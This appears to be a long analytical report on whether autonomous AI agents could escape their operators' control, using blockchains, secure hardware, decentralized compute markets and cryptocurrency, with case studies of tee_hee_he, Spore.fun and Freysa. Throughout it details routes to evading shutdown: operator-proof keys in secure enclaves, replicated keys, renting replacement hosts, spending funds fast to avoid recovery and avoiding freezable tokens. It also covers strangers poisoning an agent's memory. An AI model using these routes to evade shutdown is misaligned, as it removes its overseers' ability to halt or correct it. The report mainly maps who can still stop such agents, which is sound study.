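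The people who run a blockchain can therefore stop any contract on it if enough of them agree, but they are numerous and reluctant to do so. The fork took a month of argument and required developers, miners and exchanges to cooperate, and many of those involved had lost money in the theft. An agent that defrauded strangers of small sums would be unlikely to provoke another fork.

The fork also depended on the stolen ether staying in one place. If the thief had been able to sell it at once, good-faith buyers would soon have owned it, and a fork would have taken it from them. An agent that spends its income as it arrives would leave little for a fork to recover.

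Even a successful fork may take effect on only one of the two resulting chains. Both start with the same contracts and balances, so an agent with money in a contract before the fork would have money on each chain afterwards. Its opponents could confiscate its funds on the majority chain, leaving it with its tokens on the minority chain. Those might be worth much less but could still pay for some hosting.

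### Tornado Cash and the limits of sanctions

Tornado Cash is a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users deposit a fixed sum into a pool, which is a smart contract, and later withdraw the same sum to a new address. To withdraw, they supply a cryptographic proof that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. In May 2020, the developers gave up their power to change the pool contracts.

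In August 2022, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned Tornado Cash, barring Americans from any dealings with the service. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2024), the service was alleged to have laundered money for malicious actors, including North Korea. The designation also listed cryptocurrency addresses and the address of the service's website (Morgan Lewis, 2024).

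In response to the sanctions, the main website went offline, far fewer people used the service, and many of the firms that assemble Ethereum's blocks began to leave out transactions involving the listed addresses. The pools still accepted deposits and paid out withdrawals for anyone who could reach them by another route.

Leaving out a transaction only delays it if somebody else is willing to include it. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, and its *validators*, who replaced the miners in 2022, take turns to propose one. If a share p of the blocks comes from validators who refuse to include a transaction, it waits 12/(1 − p) seconds on average. With 80% refusing, the wait is one minute, and with 99% it is 20 minutes, which would hardly inconvenience most agents. A majority of validators could keep a contract's transactions out entirely, even if the rest would include them, by refusing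 to build on any block that contains one. The network would then abandon those blocks and nobody could use the contract, but no majority did this to Tornado Cash.

Six users of the service sued in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. OFAC had used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows the government to block property in which foreigners have an interest, so the case depended on whether unchangeable code is property. The district court sided with the Treasury. According to the law firm BCLP, the court gave "heightened deference" to OFAC's own definition of property and reasoned that the DAO behind Tornado Cash had an interest in the contracts because they earned it revenue.

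On November 26, 2024, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision. The judges found that the lower court should not have deferred to OFAC, because the Supreme Court had recently ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that courts must interpret such laws themselves. They also held that the pool contracts were not property, since nobody could own them or exclude others from using them. *Decentralized Tech Triumph*, by the law firm Dynamis, quotes the judges' suggestion that Congress might update the Carter-era act to cover modern technologies.

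The reasoning depends on the developers having surrendered the admin key in 2020. Someone who holds an admin key may be able to shut other people out of a contract, which makes the contract look much more like something that person owns. By surrendering the key, the developers also put the pools beyond the reach of this law, at least in the Fifth Circuit. A legislature could require authors to keep a means of ending their contracts, but this would not affect contracts already in place.

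The ruling was unanimous, but the law firm Reed Smith points out that it left the Justice Department largely free to investigate and prosecute the people involved in Tornado Cash. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. That August, a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Storm could not have shut down the pools even if the court had ordered him to.

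### Programs with no controller on the Internet Computer

The Internet Computer, a blockchain that the Swiss-based DFINITY Foundation launched in 2021, comes closer than Ethereum to hosting a whole agent. Its programs, called *canisters*, can be much larger than Ethereum's contracts. They can also run on a timer, without waiting for a transaction, and request data from websites. Each canister has a list of controllers, who can replace its code, stop it or delete it. An author can empty the list, after which no individual can do any of these things.

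The Internet Computer's governance body, the Network Nervous System, can remove the code from any canister, including one with no controllers, and can change the software that all the nodes run. People get votes in this body by locking up the network's token, ICP. On Ethereum, each node's owner decides whether to install a fork, but the Internet Computer's nodes install new software automatically after a vote. A change like Ethereum's 2016 fork, which took a month of argument and split the network, can therefore go through as a single proposal. The token holders who can pass a proposal form a stopping set for every canister, and a canister's author cannot exempt it.

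A canister can also run out of money. An Ethereum contract costs nothing to keep once it exists, because the people who send it transactions pay for the work. A canister pays for its own computation and storage from a prepaid balance of *cycles*. When the balance runs low, the canister freezes and stops accepting new work. If nobody adds to the balance, the network eventually deletes the canister's code and data. Anyone may add cycles, so the author can't shut the canister down by ceasing to fund it if other people keep it funded. But if a canister has no controller and costs more than it earns, nobody can change its code to reduce its running costs.

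### Why a large model does not run on Ethereum

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a standard model uses each parameter about once, multiplying it by another number and adding the result to a running total. A multiplication on Ethereum costs 5 gas and an addition costs 3, according to *Opcodes for the EVM*, a list of the network's instructions. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, therefore needs about 56 billion gas to produce one token.

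Ethereum limits the gas in each block so that ordinary computers can keep up with the network. The limit rose from 45 million to 60 million in November 2025, according to The Block's *Ethereum raises block gas limit to 60M* (2025). At that limit, generating one token of a language model's answer would take about 930 blocks, or a little over three hours, during which the network could process nothing else. A 500-token answer, or a few paragraphs, would take 65 days.

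More than 100 Ethereum developers met in Svalbard in spring 2026 and agreed that the gas limit should rise to at least 200 million after the Glamsterdam upgrade, according to *Soldøgn Interop Recap* (Beiko, 2026). At 200 million, one token would take 280 blocks, or 56 minutes, and the 500-token answer would take 19 days. The upgrade would not reduce the gas charged for arithmetic. *EIP-8007* (Silva and Dietrichs, 2025) lists the proposed price changes and includes none for computation.

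The figure of 8 gas is approximate. Fetching each parameter and keeping track of the calculation would raise it. Ethereum's instructions work on 256-bit numbers, so a skilled programmer could lower it by packing several small multiplications into one, but that would not bring the time for a token down to seconds.

The calculation would also have to be split across many transactions. *EIP-7825* (Rebuffo and Wahrstätter, 2024) proposed a cap of 16,777,216 gas per transaction, which Ethereum has since adopted. That is enough for about 2.1 million multiply-and-add steps, so a single token would need more than 3,300 transactions, and somebody would have to send and pay for each one. At a price of one billionth of an ether per unit of gas, the token would cost 56 ether. The price would also rise with heavy use, because Ethereum raises its base fee by an eighth after every full block. Filling every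 block for 20 minutes would raise the fee about 130,000-fold.

Stored at one byte per parameter, the model would take up 7 gigabytes. A contract can hold at most 24 kilobytes of code, so the model would have to be spread over nearly 300,000 contracts. At the current rate of 200 gas per byte, storing it would use the network's entire capacity for more than three days. Silva and Dietrichs list a planned rate of 1,530 gas per byte, over seven times as much.

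Removing the block limit would not solve the problem, because each node would still be too slow. Ethereum's developers are aiming for software that can process 100 million gas per second. At that speed, a node running only the model would need more than nine minutes for each token, whereas one good graphics processor can produce dozens of tokens per second from a model of this size.

Much smaller models do fit. One with 2 million parameters could run within a single transaction, and may be enough for tasks such as flagging suspicious payments. A model that can write software or find a new hosting company is thousands of times larger. If such a model runs elsewhere and the contract receives only its decisions, the contract can't verify which model produced them, or whether a person did. The usual remedy is to run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which can prove which program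 it is running.

### Which parts of an agent can be on a blockchain

An agent can't keep a password secret in a contract, because anyone can read the contract's data. Storage is also expensive. At current prices, a megabyte of notes would fill about ten blocks.

| What the agent needs | What Ethereum can provide | What has to be elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A model | A fingerprint of the model's file, to identify which model the agent should use | The file, and the computer that runs it |
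| A computer for the program | Execution of short, fixed rules, when somebody sends a transaction | The program that calls the model and carries out its decisions |
| Storage for memory | Short public records | Anything long or private |
| Keys and passwords | Rules about which keys may give the contract orders | The keys and passwords themselves |
| Money | Ether and other tokens, in a contract with no admin | Accounts with banks and card companies |
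| A network connection | None | All of it |

On Ethereum, an agent can put its money and the rules for spending it in a contract beyond its operator's control, but almost everything that lets it act runs on somebody's computer. Anyone who switches off that computer halts the agent, at least until somebody restarts it, because the contract stops receiving orders, but they do not get the money. If the contract accepts orders from only one key, and the only copy was on that computer, the money is lost to everyone. To prevent this, the contract can be written to accept orders from any computer that proves it is running the right program, so that the money remains available to whoever restarts the agent.

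## Agents sealed in secure hardware

A contract that accepts orders from any computer running the right program has to check what each computer is running. A trusted execution environment (TEE) makes that check possible and also lets a program keep secrets from the person who launched it. An operator can combine these two features to lock himself out of his own agent, though somebody can usually still turn the agent off.

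### How an operator locks himself out

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are already common. Phones use them for biometric login, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing", according to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). Some TEEs seal a single program, while Intel's TDX seals a whole virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the sealed memory, so the owner of the physical computer sees only scrambled data.

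An agent can acquire a wallet that its operator can't open in four steps:

1. The processor loads the agent's program into the sealed area and computes its fingerprint, a short number that would come out differently if one character of the program changed.
2. The program picks a random secret key and works out the matching public address. Only the address leaves the sealed area.
3. The processor issues an attestation, which contains the fingerprint and the address, and signs it with a key that the chip maker has certified.
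4. An outsider checks the signature, compiles the published source code, and confirms that it produces the same fingerprint.

The outsider then knows that the program generated the secret key and that the key has stayed inside the hardware unless the program released it. The operator never saw the key, so nobody has to trust that he kept no copy.

A smart contract can also check attestations, for a fee. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 assessment by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the gas needed to verify an Intel attestation at 4 to 5 million, which fits within one Ethereum transaction. Verifying an Amazon attestation takes about 63 million gas, nearly four times Ethereum's limit for a transaction.

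An attestation identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. A program that emails its key to its author still has a valid fingerprint, so somebody has to read the code. The attestation also doesn't show whether the program is still running an hour later.

### Updates and spare copies

Any change to the program changes its fingerprint, so a new version can't read the old version's secrets unless the old version allows it. As with a smart contract, the author must choose whether to keep the power to update the program. If it accepts any update he signs, he has kept the equivalent of an admin key, because he could install a version that prints out every password.

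Freysa, the agent that guarded a prize fund, divides the power to change its program among a committee. *Freysa*, by the pseudonymous analyst onchainlu, describes fixed periods called epochs, during which nobody can change the program. As an epoch ends, committee members publish proposed changes, which a minimum number of members must approve. The old TEE then checks the new TEE's attestation before handing over the agent's memory, and the new TEE generates new keys. Enough committee members could therefore retrieve the agent by approving a version that reveals its secrets, but only when an epoch ends.

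An agent also needs spare copies of its files and keys in case it loses its machine. According to Qu and colleagues, an agent can outlast its host only if it can move its keys, policies and memory to new machines without human help. Ordinary files are easy to copy. *TEE service governance and provisioning framework*, a proposal on a forum run by the Ethereum research organisation Flashbots, identifies files by their contents instead of their location, so copies can be stored anywhere. Keys are harder to copy safely, because each extra copy gives thieves another target.

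The engineer at Ritual describes this as a conflict between two guarantees, integrity and secrecy. Adding hosts that run the same program protects integrity, because one honest host can expose a false result. But each host that holds a secret could also leak it. Splitting the key into shares avoids this, but adds considerable delay and network traffic.

Suppose that in a given year each host has a 10% chance of disappearing and a 2% chance of breaking into its own TEE, independently of the other hosts.

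| Where the key is | Chance of losing it | Chance that someone steals it |
|---|---|---|
| One copy on one host | 10% | 2% |
| Full copies on five hosts | 0.001% | 9.6% |
| Five shares on five hosts, any three of which can sign a payment | 0.9% | 0.008% |

These figures are invented. The hosts would also not be fully independent if they all used the same model of processor, since one flaw might expose every copy. Shares also make the agent easier to stop. With full copies, all five hosts have to switch off before the agent loses access to its money, but with shares, any three are enough.

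### Why the machine's owner can still switch it off

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is designed to stop outsiders from reading an agent's data (secrecy) and from altering its data or program (integrity). It doesn't ensure that the agent keeps running (availability), because the machine's owner supplies the electricity, network connection and processor time, and can withdraw any of them without reading anything inside.

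Designers of these systems acknowledge the limitation. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a platform that protects an agent's data and program from the cloud company hosting it, but does not try to defend against denial of service. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that a host can starve an agent of resources. An outage at the service that checks attestations could also prevent a new copy of the agent from proving what it is running and obtaining its keys, even if its own machine works.

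The survey also suggests that a host may be able to work out what it is hosting. Without reading a message, the owner of a machine may see which tools an agent calls, how often it looks things up and which other agents it contacts. An owner who knows a particular agent's usual behaviour might recognise it from this traffic and shut down that one job, without having to refuse every sealed program.

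A TEE can therefore prevent the operator from retrieving an agent, but the host can still halt it. The TEE may even make halting harder to reverse, because if the host destroys the only machine that holds the keys, no one can restart the agent with its old wallet.

In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) write that an agent on a blockchain cannot die, only go bankrupt, and that anyone can revive it decades later by adding money to its wallet. Their paper is speculative design built around a fictional Ethereum standard dated 2035, but they present this part as a description of existing infrastructure. It fairly describes a smart contract. To revive a program in a TEE, however, someone must also have kept its files, a new host must start it, and a surviving machine must release its keys. Hu and Fangting expect people to contain such agents by other means, such as having stablecoin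 issuers freeze their funds.

### An X account with no human password holder

In 2024, members of the AI company Nous Research and of Teleport, a team at Flashbots, built an agent called tee_hee_he that had sole control of an X account. They wanted to show that nobody was secretly writing its posts. With earlier AI personas such as Truth Terminal, people held the passwords and could post whatever they liked.

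A program in a TEE can generate its own wallet key, but somebody else has to open its X account and therefore knows the password. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes how the team handed over such an account. They gave the sealed program the logins for an email account and an X account. The program checked that the email account had no recovery options and changed its password. It then changed the X password, linked the X account to that email address, removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all other sessions. Immediately afterwards, it obtained an attestation containing the account's name. From then on, it posted every 30 minutes.

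According to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*, a timeline by the company whose software ran the sealed machine, the agent went live on October 29, 2024. Within 90 minutes, a stranger, not the agent or its makers, had launched a cryptocurrency token called $TEE.

The agent's independence was designed to end seven days after launch, when the program would print its passwords in a log for the administrator, who could take the account back or give it to another AI. The makers also acknowledged that they could "simply pull the power plug" on the one machine that ran it. The attestation supported the narrower claim that for a week nobody else could log in to the account or alter the program.

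Even that depended on other companies. The agent sent its requests to AI models through OpenRouter, and its makers relied on that service to return the models' real answers. If OpenRouter had been dishonest, it could have written the posts itself without touching the TEE. The email provider could in principle have intercepted a password-reset message, and X could have suspended the account or given it to someone else.

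The write-up tells readers to audit the code themselves, but it has "TODO" in three places where it should direct them to the attestation and the software images. It does link to the source code and the fingerprint elsewhere. It gives no figures for how reliably the agent ran.

### Breeding agents in Spore.fun

Spore.fun left a better record of survival. Marvin Tong and Phala Network launched it on December 25, 2024, as an experiment in evolution. Each agent ran in a TEE on Phala's network, issued its own token on Solana, a blockchain popular with speculators, and had to pay for its computing from the proceeds. If the total value of its tokens reached $500,000, it could produce offspring with randomly altered settings, such as how often they posted. If it missed the target within a set time, such as 14 days, it was supposed to transfer its remaining money to a common fund and destroy itself.

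Hu and Rong (2025) studied the experiment in *Spore in the Wild*. They collected 17,214 posts from the original agent, traced transactions on Solana and interviewed two of the core developers. The original agent had 13 descendants: two in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By May 18, 2025, less than five months after launch, all 13 had stopped running. Only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

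Outside trading bots known as snipers caused much of the trouble. They watched for new tokens and bought up the initial supply in the same block, which drove away other buyers. The developers responded with a patch that spread an agent's money over seven launches and kept the one that snipers had affected least. When legitimate buyers complained, the developers wrote a second patch, which abandoned suspicious launches and published a token's address only after the early purchases looked genuine. Without these patches, the later generations might never have existed.

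People on X also found they could make an agent repeat an insult by sending it the same phrase many times, because it stored every reply in its memory. The TEE protected that memory from the machine's owner, but strangers could still write to it by replying to the agent.

Adam and Eve were two agents with identical code. When a developer proposed letting people help design the agents' offspring, Adam rejected the idea and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to what each agent had stored in its memory, not to any intention. Tong then drew up separate rules for each agent's descendants, so a human still set the rules of the experiment.

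Hu and Rong have given incompatible accounts of whether Spore.fun's developers could stop its agents. In 2025 they wrote that the developers had a "kill switch" and could terminate any agent at will. In their 2026 paper on sovereign agents, they wrote that even the original developers could not terminate one after launch. The design may have changed in between. But the earlier account is better evidence for the agents that ran, because it comes from a detailed case study with developer interviews, while the later paper uses Spore.fun only as a brief illustration. If the earlier account is right, Spore.fun doesn't deserve the near-maximal rating it gets in the later paper.

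### Freysa and its makers

Freysa launched in November 2024. According to onchainlu, it had awarded over $103,000 in five public contests by mid-February 2025. A TEE can guarantee that the model's decision reaches the wallet unaltered, but it can't stop people from persuading the model to make a bad decision.

The project's own documents support part of its claim to independence. Freysa's code repository *nitriding-agent* describes an agent that runs in an Amazon system called Nitro Enclaves and generates a random key when it starts, which only the agent can access. But an operator named in the code can change certain settings after launch by signing a message. The repository's example of such a setting is the password for Anthropic's models, so the operator could cut the agent off from its model by entering a false password. The operator can make a setting permanent, but Anthropic could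 still revoke the password.

Developers who launch a sealed agent with Freysa's template, *Unleash Your Sovereign Agent*, can easily stop it. The template has them rent an ordinary Amazon server and run the sealed program on it, and a single command, "make stop", shuts the program down. To move the agent's secrets to a second machine, the developer can set up a committee wallet that requires a minimum number of approvals.

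Nitro also relies more on its host than Intel's system does. The engineer at Ritual points out that Nitro doesn't encrypt memory and offers no protection against an Amazon insider with physical access. Amazon owns the machine, isolates the program and signs the attestation. An outsider who trusts Amazon can be fairly sure that Freysa's makers don't have the key, but Amazon could stop the agent at any time.

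### Parties that could have stopped the three agents

| Party | tee_hee_he | Spore.fun | Freysa's published design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Whoever controlled the one machine could cut its power | Phala's network could stop running the agents | The person who rented the server could stop the program with one command |
| Cloud or hosting company | Could disconnect the machine, if it was a rented one | Could disconnect the machines it supplied to Phala's network | Amazon could close the account |
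| Chip maker | Intel could stop certifying the chip, so that a new copy could not prove itself | The same, for the chips in Phala's machines | Amazon does the certifying |
| Social platform | X could suspend the account | X could cut agents off from their buyers | Not needed to guard a wallet |
| Developers | Regained the passwords after seven days | Could use the kill switch, and wrote patches for later generations | The operator could change settings, and a committee could approve updates |
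| Model supplier | OpenRouter could refuse requests | None outside Phala, because the model ran on its machines | The model's provider could revoke access |

Every column contains at least one party that could have stopped the agent without help from the others, so all three agents could have been recalled. The chip maker has the least power of these parties because it cannot remotely shut down a running program. Withdrawing its certification would matter only when somebody tried to start a new copy or a service demanded fresh proof.

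X had a lot of power over Spore.fun's agents because they needed attention to sell their tokens. It limited each account to 2,400 posts a day and required a verified phone number from accounts that used its developer tools. In April 2025 it also banned inauthentic accounts. Hu and Rong conclude that the agents were only provisionally independent as long as they relied on such gatekeepers.

Companies have continued to offer sealed agents. EigenCloud's *The sovereign AI agent era is here* advertises an AI cartoonist called Sovra that "earns for its survival" with help from human and AI contributors, and a whistleblower service whose agent runs in a TEE. These are the vendor's own descriptions, and they don't show how long the agents have run or who has tried to stop them.

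### Locked out, as long as nobody opens the machine

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers broke the protections of current TEEs and forged attestations that passed the standard checks. Intel and AMD say their chips are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and neither plans to fix existing hardware.

The credibility of an operator's claim to have locked himself out now depends on where the machine is. If it's in his own office, he might extract the keys or produce an attestation for a program he isn't running. The makers of tee_hee_he ran their agent a year before the attacks, which give no reason to think they cheated, but the same demonstration would now prove less unless someone else vouched for the machine's location. The attestation alone can't establish the location. The engineer at Ritual notes that Google publishes the start-up software for its sealed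 machines but doesn't add its own signature to the attestation, so a copy running in a basement would look the same as one in a Google data centre.

An operator is more believably locked out when the agent runs in a guarded data centre, where the operator can't get near the hardware. But the company that owns the data centre can switch the agent off, and courts can find the data centre. An agent that moves to obscure machines to escape such companies gives the owners of those machines more opportunity to break in and take the agent's money.

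Forged attestations also endanger agents that rely on spare copies. If a contract or another TEE releases the agent's keys to any machine whose attestation passes verification, a forger can collect them and then spend the agent's money or start a rival copy. The original could keep running, still outside the operator's control.

According to the engineer at Ritual, every TEE network that published a response to the attacks either already required more than an attestation before a machine could join or added further checks. Secret Network, for example, admits machines hosted on Microsoft's Azure without individual approval, because Microsoft vouches for them. Other machines must be on an approved list or be admitted by a vote.

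Two projects aim to make such vouching more widely available. Intel has designed a system in which any hosting company can sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, though the tools for using it were not ready when the engineer wrote. Proof of Cloud, an alliance that includes Phala, sends human witnesses to confirm where machines are. This is slow because they have to verify each processor separately. An agent that can use only approved machines has fewer possible hosts, and those who grant approval can withhold it.

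One reader of the assessment objected that it explained why nobody should trust TEEs and then recommended trusting a few cloud companies. The engineer replied that the attacks require possession of the machine, which large data centres prevent, but conceded that a government might compel a company to cooperate. The assessment also suggests, as speculation, that a government with power over both the cloud company and the chip maker could recover a sealed program's secrets, and so retrieve an agent that its own operator cannot access.

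Researchers are working on chips that would resist physical tampering without anyone having to vouch for them, though the owner could still unplug the hardware. One part of this effort is a four-year programme to develop a chip for signing messages. A complete trusted execution environment (TEE) of this kind still needs a feasibility study.

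## Decentralized compute markets and the agent's need for money

An agent can survive the loss of its machine if it can quickly rent another without anybody's permission. Decentralized compute markets let anyone with cryptocurrency do this. They make each host easy to replace, but every host charges, so an agent that relies on them needs a steady supply of money that nobody can freeze.

### How Akash rents out a computer

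Akash is a marketplace for computing power that keeps its records on its own blockchain. The owners of the computers, known as providers, range from data centres to people with a few graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run. Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* explains how a customer, or tenant, rents a machine:

1. The tenant describes the program and the hardware it needs, sets a maximum price and puts down a deposit of at least about $5.
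2. The blockchain publishes this order for about five minutes. Providers who are willing to run the program reply with a price, usually within two minutes.
3. The tenant accepts one of the bids, which creates a lease and fixes the price.
4. The tenant sends the full instructions directly to the provider, whose machine normally starts the program within a minute.
5. About every six seconds, when the blockchain adds a block, the provider receives an instalment from the deposit.

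Instalments of one cent add up to $6 an hour, or $144 a day, so the minimum deposit would last 50 minutes. Akash recommends depositing enough for 30 to 90 days for services meant to run indefinitely.

A program can rent computing power on a decentralized market because it needs only a key and some tokens. *Q1 2026 Report* (Javed, 2026), Akash's own account of the quarter, describes AkashGuard, a prototype that came third in one track of a San Francisco hackathon in February. It checks a set of services every 30 seconds. If one has failed and the AI model is more than 70% confident of its diagnosis, AkashGuard closes the lease, places a new order, accepts a bid and waits for the replacement to start. The prototype performed every step of a move to a new host without human help. A program can't do this for itself once its own machine has stopped, so an agent would need a second copy elsewhere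 to notice the failure and rent the replacement.

### Who can end a lease

The tenant can close a lease at any time and get back the unspent deposit. Anyone who holds the tenant's key counts as the tenant, so an operator can switch his agent off if he kept a copy of its key, but not if he let the agent generate its own key in a trusted execution environment. A lease also ends when the deposit runs out, and the program stops immediately. Akash sends no warning, so the agent has to watch its own balance.

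Providers can end leases too, and until June 2026 tenants had no way to insist on notice. Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation* introduced an optional notice period of between one hour and 30 days. A provider who has agreed to one can't close the lease until the period ends, and collects rent until then. But these rules govern only what the blockchain records, and the provider can still unplug the machine. A day's notice gives an agent plenty of time to move its files, but if it gets none it has to rely on copies it has already made.

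Each provider decides what to host. Akash Network's instructions for providers explain how to list the jobs on a machine, inspect each one's configuration and close its lease. The provider receives the full configuration only after the tenant has accepted its bid, so it usually rejects a program by ending the lease after it has begun. In 2023, Akash Network's *Praetor (Provider Client) Funding* requested money to build moderation tools that would let providers ensure they hosted only content they had approved. An agent removed by one provider can place a new order a few minutes later, and the next provider may not recognise it unless providers share a list of unwanted programs.

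People who hold AKT, Akash's token, can also vote to change the rules for everyone. In March 2026, 99.7% of votes approved a new way of paying, according to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*. Tenants had paid in a version of the stablecoin USDC. Now the system uses their money to buy AKT, destroys the AKT and gives them credits called ACT, each worth about a dollar, which they can spend only on computing. A program that could pay only the old way could not have rented anything new after the change.

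Akash may make a bigger change by leaving its own blockchain. *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* (Daodu, 2026) reports that 97.3% backed moving the AKT token to the Solana blockchain in a vote that ended on November 2. Moving the marketplace will take a separate vote, for which Akash has set no date. An agent with a capable model could read the announcement and adapt, but it would have to do so before its deposit ran out.

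The validators, the computers that maintain Akash's blockchain, are another point of control. NodeStake's *Akash* lists 90 of them, and five hold a third of the tokens that determine voting power. On blockchains of this type, validators with more than two-thirds of the voting power must approve each block, so those five could stop the blockchain by acting together. Programs already running would not stop with it, but their hosts would no longer receive payment, and nobody could rent a new machine through the market.

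### How few machines there are

Any computer owner can join Akash as a provider, but few do. TokenPost, citing the research firm Messari, reports an average of 58 active providers in the first quarter of 2026, down from 63 in the previous quarter. The number of GPUs on offer fell by 57.5% to 334, of which tenants were using 84. *Akash Network AKT*, a blog post citing Akash's own console, lists 61 providers and 249 GPUs in June, with 119 of the GPUs in use.

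An agent that calls a model hosted elsewhere can run on an ordinary processor, and Akash had 11,690 virtual processors on offer, about three-quarters of them idle. To keep such an agent off Akash entirely, someone would have to persuade about 60 providers to refuse it, which is close to the 40 hosts in the hypothetical example of a stopping set. That would be tedious but possible, especially as the number of providers has been flat or falling.

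Fewer providers control the powerful GPUs that an agent needs to run a large model of its own. Overclock Labs, the company behind Akash, says it has brought more than 1,100 high-end GPUs to the network with money from a community fund. In early 2026, several of its contracts for them were about to expire. Akash Network's *PIP3.5 — GPU Capacity Maintenance via Provider Incentive Program* requested $789,768 to keep 120 of these GPUs for another year, and warned that capacity would leave the network without the money. Token holders approved the request. If all 120 were among the 249 GPUs that the console counted in June, nearly half of Akash's GPUs depended on contracts held by one company. Overclock Labs also finds customers for these GPUs and collects the revenue, according to Akash Network's *PIP Spot and Reservation Revenue Share Proposal* (2026).

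A machine listed on a compute market may not be available to rent. In *Akash Network*, a review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel tried to rent a single H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, when Akash listed 64 providers. They could get neither that nor the slightly older H100. They then asked for several less powerful GPUs and received no bids for hours. An agent that lost its GPU at such a moment would have to wait or use a smaller AI model that runs on an ordinary processor.

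Akash is trying to broaden its supply with Homenode, a programme that lets people rent out gaming GPUs from home. If many people join, agents will have far more hosts to choose from. The programme was still in early access in the spring, and owners have to register with Akash to take part.

Spreading the machines among many owners doesn't help an agent that can reach them only through one company. Aethir, another decentralized GPU network, launched a service called Aethir Mesh on June 3, 2026. Own Your Mind's *Compute providers are climbing the stack* (2026) describes it as a proprietary interface to open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V4, that run on Aethir's network. While a tenant on Akash deals with the owner of a particular machine and can try another if that owner refuses, a customer of Aethir Mesh who loses access to the interface loses every machine behind it, just as a customer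 of OpenAI would.

### Freezing an agent's money

An agent with 60 possible hosts may still keep all its money in a token that one company can freeze. The two largest stablecoins are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle. Each is a smart contract that records who owns how many tokens and includes a blacklist that only the issuer controls. Once the issuer blacklists an agent's address, the contract blocks transfers of the tokens there, even though the agent still has its key. Tether can also permanently destroy the tokens at a blacklisted address, according to the security company BlockSec.

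Circle and Tether use their power to blacklist addresses very differently. AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* counted the addresses each company blacklisted. Batycka reports in *Tether freezes 30x more value than Circle as stablecoin blacklists surge* that Circle acts mainly on orders from courts and regulators. BlockSec found that Tether often acts on a verified police request and doesn't always require a court order.

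| | USDT (Tether) | USDC (Circle) |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses frozen, 2023–2025 | 7,268 | 372 |
| Value frozen | $3.29 billion | $109 million |
| Average per address | About $453,000 | About $293,000 |
| What happens next | Tether may destroy the tokens and issue new ones | Circle leaves the tokens frozen |

Tether has since become more active. The law firm EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* reports that Tether blacklisted 4,858 addresses in the twelve months to mid-2026, and that only 3.6% of all blacklisted addresses have ever come off the list. On November 12, Tether announced a task force with the Tron blockchain and the analysis company Chainalysis to freeze criminal funds on Tron without waiting for a report. The Korean journalist 채 (2026) writes in *테더·트론·체이널리시스, 신고 기다리지 않고 트론 USDT 범죄자금 선제 동결한다* that Tether has now frozen more than $7 billion across 73 countries, but that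 the task force has no verified results yet.

Stablecoin issuers can freeze funds within hours when the sums are large. In late October 2026, thieves whom investigators linked to North Korea stole $6.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, reports that Tether quickly froze about $1.57 billion and Circle more than $800 million. Binance put the total frozen, including by smaller issuers, at about $3 billion, less than half the amount stolen.

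Other freezes have taken much longer. Israel published a seizure notice for 39 addresses in June 2023, but 34 of them stayed unfrozen until March 2024, according to a report by Democratic staff in the US Senate. EconoTimes' *Senate Democratic Staff Cite More Than $34.6 Million in USDT Outflows* (2026) reports that more than $34.6 million left the wallets after the notice. Tether's chief executive defended the company's broader record.

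An issuer is unlikely to target an agent that holds a few hundred dollars, since the average frozen address held hundreds of thousands. But the agent could still lose its money if a customer pays it in stolen tokens. Daodu points out that an issuer can blacklist an innocent holder whose address has received such tokens, and an agent that sells its services to strangers can't easily find out where their money came from.

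Bitcoin and ether have no issuer and no blacklist. To stop an agent from spending them, its opponents would have to get most of the network to reject its transactions or change its balance, as Ethereum did after the theft from The DAO. But this protection also depends on which network the tokens are on. After the Binance theft, a council with emergency powers over Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, froze 8,425 ether, worth about $19 million.

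Holding ether also exposes the agent to swings in ether's price. Many customers prefer to pay in dollars or stablecoins, so the agent may have to accept a freezable token and then exchange it, which gives the issuer a short time to freeze it. A deposit on Akash is safer from issuers because the agent has already converted its money into ACT. Even if an issuer froze its wallet, the agent would keep running until the deposit ran out.

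### How long the money lasts

An agent's survival time in days is its reserve divided by its daily costs minus its daily income. An agent with $600 in reserve, costs of $20 a day and income of $8 a day loses $12 a day and lasts 50 days. If its income equals or exceeds its costs, the reserve never runs out.

An agent that runs its own model could realistically cost about $20 a day. Overclock Labs budgeted $0.82 an hour, or $19.68 a day, for each A100, an older data-centre GPU. An agent that uses a model provider needs much less hardware. Akash's first-quarter revenue works out at under $5 a day per active lease, but this kind of agent also has to pay for every request to the model.

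| Change to the example | Reserve | Daily cost | Daily income | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600 | $20 | $8 | 50 |
| The reserve is in ether, which falls by 40% | $360 | $20 | $8 | 30 |
| An issuer freezes $200 | $400 | $20 | $8 | 33 |
| The agent runs a second copy that earns nothing | $600 | $40 | $8 | 19 |
| Income doubles | $600 | $20 | $16 | 150 |
| The agent finds a host at half the price | $600 | $10 | $8 | 300 |

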